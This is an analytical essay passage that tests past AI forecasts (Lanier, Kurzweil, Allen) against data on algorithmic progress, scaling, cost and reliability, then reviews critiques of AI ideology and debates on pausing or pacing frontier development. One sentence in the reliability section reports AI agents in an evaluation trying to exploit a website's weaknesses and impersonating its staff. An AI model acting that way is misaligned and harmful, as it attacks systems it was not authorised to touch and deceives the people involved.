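Allen and Greaves also complained, as Lanier had, that AI programs were brittle. They wrote that a medical program might contain immense detail about the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* guessed that human-level AI would probably not be far off by the time a machine could make that inference. Within about ten years, language models could make it.

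Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He argued that the brain repeats the same structures many times, so scientists would not have to study every circuit separately. To show that software was improving, he quoted the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better methods for the remaining factor of 43,000. But this problem, like Kurzweil's earlier examples, has a known right answer, so the speedup is weak evidence about software for a task that nobody can define.

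Kurzweil and Allen both assumed that people would have to understand the brain to match it. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon disagreed in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), pointing out that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, although the programs that eventually succeeded did not come from scans.

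### Better methods for well-defined problems

Katja Grace measured algorithmic progress for MIRI in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She studied standard logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Better methods had contributed between 50 and roughly 100 percent as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly steady from year to year. This is far from the standstill Lanier described, though Grace needed fields with good records, which may be the ones where people were trying hardest.

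In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied a wider range of algorithms. They traced 113 families through textbooks and more than a thousand papers, and found that about half had improved little or not at all. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% of families for a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

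The reason is arithmetic. Suppose that someone replaces a method that takes *n*² steps with one that takes *n* log₂ *n*. The gain is

n² / (n log₂ n) = n / log₂ n

which is about 100 for a thousand items and 33 million for a billion. Lanier had treated the growth of problems as a reason for pessimism, but the same growth makes a better method more valuable, provided that somebody finds one.

### Programs that learn

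The software that mattered most improved in a different way. Researchers had no working procedure for understanding English that they could speed up, so they stopped trying to write one themselves and trained neural networks on examples.

A network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the code for the calculation, and training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error *E* in the answer, and works out how *E* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

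new w = w − s × (∂E/∂w)

Here *s* is a small number that controls the size of the step. The computer repeats this for enormous numbers of examples.

The method works only because a small change to a weight has a small effect on the answer. Lanier said in 2006 that ordinary software lacks this property, and that attempts to evolve software had failed for this reason. A network has billions of slight differences for training to act on. In Parnas's terms, the network behaves more like a radio's volume knob, even though it runs on a digital computer.

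Training also removes a source of brittleness in hand-written programs, which fail on cases their programmers forgot. A network trained on millions of carelessly typed sentences can usually handle another. Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", and a trained network is largely a store of statistics.

The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest. Their network failed to name the object in five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. They added some useful tricks, but the basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. Their main advantages over earlier researchers were more than a million labelled pictures and two fast graphics cards made for video games.

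Lanier had considered and dismissed this route because he thought that fast-changing layers never change very much. He was right that no network had a sudden insight and rewrote its operating system, and many still ran on Linux in 2026. But his general rule failed, because by then networks of much the same design could translate, write programs and prove theorems, depending on how people had trained them.

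Learned programs were still brittle in some ways. Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a network could mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. No single line of code causes such a mistake, so an engineer cannot fix it by correcting one. Lanier's complaint that his colleagues no longer cared how their programs worked therefore became more relevant as the programs improved.

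### How much of the progress came from scale

Until 2017, most of the best language programs were recurrent networks, commonly LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry a summary forward. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the Transformer, which can use any earlier word directly when it processes a given word. It can also process all the words of a training passage at once.

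Researchers measure the progress of such programs by how much less computation they need for the same performance. Ho and colleagues compared 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster reduction, by a factor of four to eight each year, based on two families of models. Published estimates range from a factor of three to a factor of sixty each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

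Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold one. Even after adding published figures for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

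They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The advantage grows with the size *C* of the training run, roughly as

advantage = constant × C^g

where *g* is above zero. If *g* were 0.2, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the advantage four times as large. Extending their curves to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

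| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the total is a very long extrapolation, and a small error in *g* would change it greatly. It also leaves a gap of about 6.5-fold from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which better data may explain. The dependence on scale is better established than the exact figures.

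This dependence can make progress appear where nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that differ only in size. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs but does not improve when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

The record therefore supports the fifth belief on Lanier's list, that Moore's law improves the quality of information systems as well as their quantity, more than he expected. Faster hardware turned the Transformer from a modest improvement into a huge one, although it did not produce the design. In small training runs, algorithms had improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law brings in ten years.

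Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson reached a similar conclusion in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to divide each score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning among compute, improvements shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and a remainder. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, while shared improvements had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

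For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that the main developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and some companies were far more efficient than others. Better software therefore mostly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, while larger size extended those abilities. The data end before much of the later work on training models to reason at length, which may have changed how much software and size each contribute.

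Moore's law accounts for only part of that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about five times a year, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives about 1.4 times a year. Most of the difference came from higher spending. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

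### Falling prices and the strength of the brake

Lanier had predicted that software would make some things more expensive even as hardware got cheaper, but the price of machine reasoning fell. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a graduate-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

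This measurement reflects cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions as well as better software. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. One of their readers added that investors were covering the companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall. Earlier estimates varied just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

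Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports an attempt to separate the causes of the fall for models that anyone can download. Hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about 3.2-fold. If those rates also held for the models Roodman and Bye tracked, they would explain a fourfold fall each year, leaving a factor of about three for pricing and everything else. Even the 3.2-fold rate for algorithms is much faster than Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, although the two measure different things.

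Tadepalli also offers a way to measure the complexity brake. The test is how much more efficient AI becomes each time the total research effort doubles:

r = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. AI systems that do research could then supply the effort for the next doubling, and progress would speed up. If *r* is below 1, the brake wins. Tadepalli's central estimates, in logarithmic units per year, are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, so

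r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. A second condition, which looks easier to meet, is that AI must take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough to keep the remaining human work from becoming a bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but this figure reflects the spread of the evidence and is not a probability.

These figures show that Allen and Greaves were right about the brake. The leading laboratories had been increasing their staff about 2.4-fold a year, and the same model predicts that progress would have slowed without that growth or machines to replace it. In 2007 Yudkowsky had not measured whether AI could overcome the brake, and the answer is still unknown. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If large gains appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest,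 a shortage of compute could slow even very productive machine researchers.

### Lanier's "unforeseen intellectual achievements"

Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome software's problems without new achievements, so his defenders could argue that deep learning and the Transformer were exactly what he meant. Deep learning is a poor example because researchers knew its basic methods well before 2000, and Lanier explicitly rejected the approach. In 1999 Kurzweil had even proposed training large networks to read and then having them read everything, which is close to what the makers of language models did.

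The Transformer is a better candidate, since nobody in 2000 had described it. A rough way to judge its importance is to ask how long larger computers would have taken to make up for its absence. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at 352-fold for the training runs of 2023, and they use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. The delay would have been

ln 352 / ln 4.1 ≈ 4.2 years

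If computing power had grown only at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, the delay would have been about seventeen years. The true delay would probably have been longer than four years, because an LSTM must read words in order and is hard to spread across thousands of chips. Companies might also have refused to spend so much on a less efficient method. Later ideas helped as well. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the step from conventional models to ones that reason at length was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

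Lanier's claim, as he worded it, was partly right. New ideas were important, and a forecaster could not have predicted their timing from a hardware chart alone. But they sped up an approach that was already known, and they did not depend on first solving the general problem of unwieldy software. His reassurance held up less well than the claim itself, because the ideas arrived in less than twenty years.

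AI did not advance by Kurzweil's preferred plan either, which was to copy the brain's methods region by region. Neural networks borrow loosely from biology, and designers of image recognition took some inspiration from the visual system, but the Transformer is not a model of any known brain region. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. The human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not by itself explain what the circuits compute. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would be slow, but they mistakenly thought AI had to wait for it.

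### Reliability in 2026

Lanier's prediction about reliability held up best. He called it "essentially impossible" to make complicated software both reliable and easy to modify.

A high score on a single try can hide unreliability. If a model is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently, it will get five answers in a row right

0.97^5 ≈ 86%

of the time, and a long job contains many more than five steps.

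Real jobs are also less structured than exams. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that none, not even the two that led its overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees. The month before, during another organisation's evaluation, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data.

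The success of machines in mathematics is evidence against this. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had. AlphaProof wrote its answers for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

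The checker explains how an unreliable program can produce a reliable proof. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 10% of being correct, fifty independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct answer. George Dyson had hoped to get reliable results from bad code. Voting could not provide them because copies of a program share its mistakes, but a checker needs only one correct answer, which it can recognise while discarding the failures.

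Most software can't be checked this way. Mathematicians had already settled exactly what Fermat's theorem says, but a programmer writing serving code must also work out what the code should do, which Brooks considered the hard part. Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that machines can do difficult work when a computer can check the result, but weaker evidence about work that people must judge.

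Unreliability may also be a delay more than a barrier. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Suppose, as one simple model does, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. If its horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *T* is

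2^(−T/h)

An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes, or *h*/69. Closing that gap takes about six doublings, so if the trend continued, later agents would complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time in a little over two years. METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs and a computer can usually score them, so agents may lag further behind on real work. Yet nothing in this record looks like the permanent limit that "essentially impossible" suggests. Lanier's prediction that computers would not become virtuoso engineers before about 2050 already looks doubtful at the halfway point.

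### The forecasts compared

Lanier made one confident prediction in favour of machines, that a program would win the cash prize in the annual Turing test contest, the Loebner Prize. He was wrong about the prize, since the contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its main prize, but programs soon showed the ability he expected by passing a similar test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

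Lanier's "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be busy maintaining computers, did not arrive. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, is also evidence against his pessimism about biology, though it is an unusually successful example. In 2020 it learned to predict the shapes of most proteins with high accuracy. It did not need software to connect every laboratory's private tools, because biologists had spent decades depositing protein structures in one public database.

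Kurzweil was roughly right about when conversational machines would arrive but mostly wrong about why. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020. A $699 graphics card of that year managed about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he predicted. He had assumed that computing power per dollar would double every year, which was far too fast. But he also underestimated how quickly methods would improve and did not foresee that companies would spend billions of dollars on a single kind of program, which partly made up for the slower hardware progress. His forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks good, although his bet with Kapor requires a much longer conversation than five minutes.

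Moravec predicted the right decade for powerful machine intelligence but the wrong order of development. He expected engineers to retrace evolution through lizards, mice and monkeys, but programs learned to converse and prove theorems without passing through those stages. McCarthy would say only that the necessary ideas might take five years or 500. He was not wrong, but his answer was of little use to anyone who had to plan for AI.

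More recent forecasts give a cleaner test, because the forecasters wrote down numbers and the deadlines have passed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022, and he scored them in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best program to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50%. They also underestimated performance on a broad test of knowledge. But they slightly overestimated how well programs would recognize deliberately altered images, the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues had found. These results fit Lanier's complaint about brittleness better than his doubts about progress.

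Steinhardt's scores do not settle the older dispute, because they cover only one year, and whoever predicts the most progress will look best when progress is fast. Sceptics would have easily outscored the leading researchers who expected in 1970 that general intelligence would arrive within a decade. But the result in mathematics is evidence against treating slow progress in the past as the safe guess for the future, as both Lanier and the forecasters Steinhardt scored tended to do.

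## The inevitability argument from 2015 to 2026

Machines acquired many of the abilities Lanier had doubted, but this does not settle the inevitability claim, which is about what people could have prevented. Lanier kept attacking the claim after 2014, and by 2022 some of the people who most feared that machines would take over from humans were attacking it too. In 2026 a leading company held back a training run, and forecasters estimated how much difference this would make.

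### AI as an ideology

In March 2020 Lanier restated his case in the *Wired* article *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, written with the economist Glen Weyl, a colleague at Microsoft. Weyl and Lanier (2020) noted that "nanotechnology" refers to size, which anyone can measure, while "AI" refers to whatever tasks people regard as intelligent. They proposed a second description for every AI system. For example, if the usual description is that a machine has learned to tell cats from dogs, the second is that people supplied examples that defined the visual difference for the first time. They thought the usual description "can distract from the responsibility of humans."

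Lanier had criticized six beliefs in 2000, but he and Weyl now reduced the ideology to one core belief, that technologies designed by a small elite can and should become independent of most of humanity and eventually replace it. They compared this with central planning, whose supporters also thought it desirable or inevitable that a system built by a few experts would replace most people's judgement. This comparison works better than Lanier's earlier one with Marxism because it depends on who makes the decisions, not on whether anyone holds a theory of everything. Weyl and Lanier ended by adapting a saying attributed to Edmund Burke, writing that an automated dystopia needs only "that liberal democracy accept it as inevitable."

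They also called the replacement of humanity a "mirage", which again raises Dennett's question of why anyone should resist something impossible. Their answer has to be that in the dystopia, people would still do the work, unpaid and out of sight, for a few companies that credit the work to machines.

Some of their reasons for calling it a mirage have held up better than others. They argued that programs can train themselves without human data only on problems that someone can define precisely, such as board games and some mathematics. That was a good guess about where machines would advance fastest, though they dismissed such problems as rare. They also wrote that a single human mind had more computing capacity than all the world's computers together, and that this was unlikely to change soon. Estimates of the brain's capacity vary so much that whether this was true depends on which one is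 used. By the higher of Kurzweil's estimates, 10^16 calculations a second, about 330 graphics cards that sold for $699 each that year would have matched a brain.

### Crediting the people behind the data

Lanier's next major statement was *There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He proposed treating such programs as tools rather than creatures. He described GPT-4 as a form of social collaboration, something like a much larger Wikipedia mashed together using statistics.

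Lanier had changed his mind about bad software, which in 2000 he had called the species' best insurance. He now welcomed the new programs because they were less brittle, and hoped they would spare people from having to conform to rigid screens. He also accepted that people might design or run the technology badly enough to drive themselves extinct, and argued that mythologising it made this more likely. His example of bad integration was the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic feature counteracted the pilots' inputs and caused two fatal crashes. Boeing had not clearly explained to the pilots how the feature worked.

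His remedy was "data dignity". When a model produces something valuable, the company running it would trace the people whose work contributed most to the result, acknowledge them and perhaps pay them. For an animated film about talking cats in a world of oil paint, the main contributors might be certain painters, cat portraitists and voice actors. Unions and guilds would bargain for their members. Lanier thought the same records would help explain a model's behaviour. If a chatbot became manipulative, its users could find out that it was drawing on a particular soap opera.

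The difficulty is in measuring who mattered. A natural measure compares the value *V* of a result from a model trained on all the data, *D*, with the value when one person's contribution, *i*, is missing:

influence of i = V(D) − V(D without i)

If a thousand photographs teach a model what cats look like, and any nine hundred would have been enough, removing one photograph changes nothing. Measured this way, each photographer's influence is zero, even though the model could not draw a cat if all the photographs were removed. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, avoids this problem by averaging each person's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. It would give the thousand photographers equal shares, but calculating it exactly for a large model would take too many training runs to be feasible. Lanier suggested starting with a few unusual contributors and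 adding others later, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how far the accounting should go.

He has kept to this position. In March 2025 he wrote about artificial companions in another New Yorker essay, *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*. The title recalls his old point that in a Turing test the person may be the one who changes. In 2026 he discussed AI with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in a *StarTalk* podcast episode that Pangambam (2026) transcribed. Lanier said there that Microsoft lets him criticise the company as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it.

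Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reported Lanier's argument from that conversation. Lanier said that engineers treat a model as a black box, but that it contains only people, in the form of their data and work. He argued that once engineers accept this, problems such as security and invented answers become manageable. That may be true of faults a model has copied from somebody's text. But by 2026 companies also trained models by trial and error on tasks that a computer could score, and faults learned that way may not come from anyone's writing.

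That November, the Taiwanese report *傑倫·拉尼爾警告* (商傳媒, 2026) said that Lanier had accused AI companies of repeating the mistakes of social media. He feared that they would design products to be addictive, and urged them to explore non-addictive chatbots. He still questioned the habit of treating chatbots as a new species.

### Other critics of the ideology

Boran also reported that Lanier attributed the belief that AI is a new being to highly paid young men who think they are the centre of the universe and so naturally think they are making God. By then, other writers had developed similar criticisms at greater length.

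In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped seven overlapping movements under an acronym formed from their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements inspired much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also accused AGI developers of using the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability.

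That last accusation closely resembles Lanier's, and the extropians and singularitarians were his opponents in 2000. But Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on his. Unlike Lanier, who identified beliefs, they identify movements and work from the history of eugenics. He worried about wealthy parents altering their children's genes, but as a future consequence of technology, not as the origin of the wish to build it.

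Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, resemble Lanier in a different way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. Their reasons come mostly from economic history. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and institutions to absorb AI at a similar pace, however quickly AI methods improve. That would give people time to respond. The argument does not depend on Lanier's view of consciousness or his theory of software. It is less reassuring about a laboratory that uses AI to improve its own AI, because the laboratory does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt the technology.

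The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also wrote about an AGI "mythology". It complained that promoters presented AGI as the next step after language models but offered little beyond speculation about how large that step would be.

Critics who look for one ideology can group together people who want opposite things. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviewed a book by the science writer Adam Becker that opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and mansions with robot servants. Farrell mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. But by 2023 Yudkowsky was calling on governments to shut down the kind of work OpenAI did. The two men may agree about what superhuman machines could do, but that view evidently does not commit them both to building the machines or to thinking that nobody can stop their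 development.

The usual reply to the charge of ideology is that a belief's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton promoted eugenics while he was developing the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and scientists with no sympathy for eugenics use both every day. Suppose, to take the worst case, that a believer would predict superhuman machines whatever the evidence showed. By Bayes's rule,

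odds after hearing the prediction = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true / chance of hearing it if false)

The two chances are equal here, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A listener should ignore the prediction and look for other evidence, but has no reason to think superhuman machines *less* likely than before.

A movement's origins matter more when the question is what people ought to do. Gebru and Torres mainly wanted to know why so many researchers treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. If a movement has a history of ranking some lives above others, that is a good reason to look closely at whose interests its plans neglect, even if all its predictions are correct.

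### Safety researchers against inevitability

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had earlier measured algorithmic progress for MIRI, published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She had noticed that many people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing its development, as if that were impossible or only cranks would suggest it. She listed valuable technologies that people had delayed or abandoned, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. In another of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

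Her list extends the one Brown and Duguid gave Joy, and it has the same limits. Few of her examples could have given a country or company as much power as superhuman AI might, and the vaccine ban shows that restraint can be a terrible mistake. But she only needed to show that strong incentives do not guarantee that people will build something.

Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race. In an ordinary race the winner gains something. If the machine would kill everyone, including its builders, the first to finish gains nothing, and a country that understands this has no reason to hurry. But countries may disagree about the danger, and one that thinks the machine is safe will still want to win.

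An open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their most ambitious work for at least six months. The people Lanier had accused of believing in predestination were now asking everyone to change course. Lanier, who had friends among the organisers, doubted that they had a workable plan. He found the idea "too hazy" and asked what level of progress would allow the pause to end.

By 2026, proposals for controlling the pace of AI development had become more detailed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. It quoted an open letter asking for an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The group went further that December in *Reacting to Dario's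 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time to negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead.

The definition of pacing addresses part of Lanier's objection because it requires someone to name the level of capability, but it does not specify when to lift the restriction. The AI Futures Project would wait until people know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous systems safely, but there is no agreed test for that.

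### The argument from competition

The strongest case for inevitability rests on competition, not on anyone's ideology. Each developer might prefer that nobody build superior machines, but none can stop the others. Vinge made this argument about countries in 1993. A report summarised by Fudan University applied it to companies, arguing that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. The report therefore proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, in a way that others could verify.

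A few lines of arithmetic show how much depends on the others. Let *g* be the chance that things go well if a careful company stays in front, and *r* the chance if it drops out and its rivals lead. Let *s* be the chance that everyone else stops when the careful company does, and assume that nothing goes wrong in that case. Stopping is the better choice if

s + (1 − s) × r > g

which is the same as

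s > (g − r) / (1 − r)

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used figures of about 80% for *g* and 60% for *r* to explain why Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not simply stop. With those numbers, stopping makes sense only if the chance that the others follow is above 50%. That chance may be close to 0% without an agreement, but it might be close to 100% under a treaty that inspectors could enforce. The company should then stop, even if its opinions about risk have not changed.

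Competition gives a company a reason to continue when it acts alone, but also a reason to want an agreement. The argument supports inevitability only if agreement is impossible, which is a political claim that the arithmetic does not establish.

A company deciding whether to stop would also have to estimate *g* and *r* for itself, and it has an interest in believing that it is safer than its rivals. If four companies each believe they would be safer in the lead than any of the others, all four will continue, and at least three will be wrong. If a company is no safer than its rivals, *g* equals *r*, and even a small chance that the others would follow is reason enough to stop. These calculations ignore the benefits of AI, which would weaken the case for stopping.

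Weyl and Lanier had rejected the international version of the argument in 2020. Many people in the West feared that China would win because it collected more data with less concern for privacy, and that the first country to reach superhuman intelligence would dominate. Weyl and Lanier thought democracies should compete differently, with technologies that citizens help to govern, and cited Taiwan as a model. They wrote that a race for AI "gives up the game before it begins." This is persuasive if superhuman intelligence is impossible, but if it is possible, a country that declines to race needs some other way to protect itself from one that does.

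In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a position between the two. He denied that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it, which is consistent with Lanier's view. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

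Only the first of these reasons is about competition. The other two would apply even without a rival, so Amodei was mostly defending a choice. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He thereby separated what one company does from what happens to the industry, as Lanier had done when he insisted that particular people do particular things.

Amodei hoped that Anthropic could lead what he called a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices. He said that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in adopting the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this effect was real but did not justify the harm, because a company that races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety also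 encourages its competitors to race. Its competitors then have more reason to believe that someone will build superintelligence, which is how Lanier's self-fulfilling prophecy would work.

### What a six-week delay achieved

Anthropic had already slowed down a little. It postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait,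 initially 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress. The figures below are medians, and Lifland stressed that the estimates for the longer wait were uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
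| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The delay was short partly because Anthropic's other research continued, so the run could start in January with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the process in which each AI model helps build the next. In the model, the 14-day wait delays the point when machines can do all AI research by about 14 days and the point when they can do nearly all office work by about 28 days, as if developers had to wait once before the first milestone and twice in total before the second.

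Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was comparing the six weeks with a company's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was considering how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, it would have given up half of it to delay those capabilities by less than half a week. The competition argument is most convincing in a case like this, where the company loses much of its lead and the rest of the world gains very little time.

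The postponement was meant to improve security and alignment, though, and those improvements may matter more than the date. Outsiders also had difficulty checking it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one pretraining run and would have moved its computers to other work anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that ad hoc slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing that applied to every leading developer.

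These estimates do not support the inevitability claim. They show that one small, voluntary measure has a small effect, and the same model predicts that a stricter rule would cause a delay of months. Lifland thought even months were far too short. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Such an agreement may be unlikely, but negotiators could still reach one.

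The group's forecasts depend on human choices too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that in 2027 a company would probably have AI researchers good enough to replace the best human ones, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". One reason was an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Kurzweil had drawn curves that wars and depressions barely disturbed. These forecasters expected the machines sooner than he had, but their date assumed that people would not intervene.

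### The responsibility gap

Lanier's argument that people are responsible for what machines do was easy to defend when machines followed instructions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines had changed this. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he observed that the maker or user of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does because they control it and can foresee its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that its maker could not have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker would be unjust and that, because the machine can't be blamed either, nobody would be responsible for some harms.

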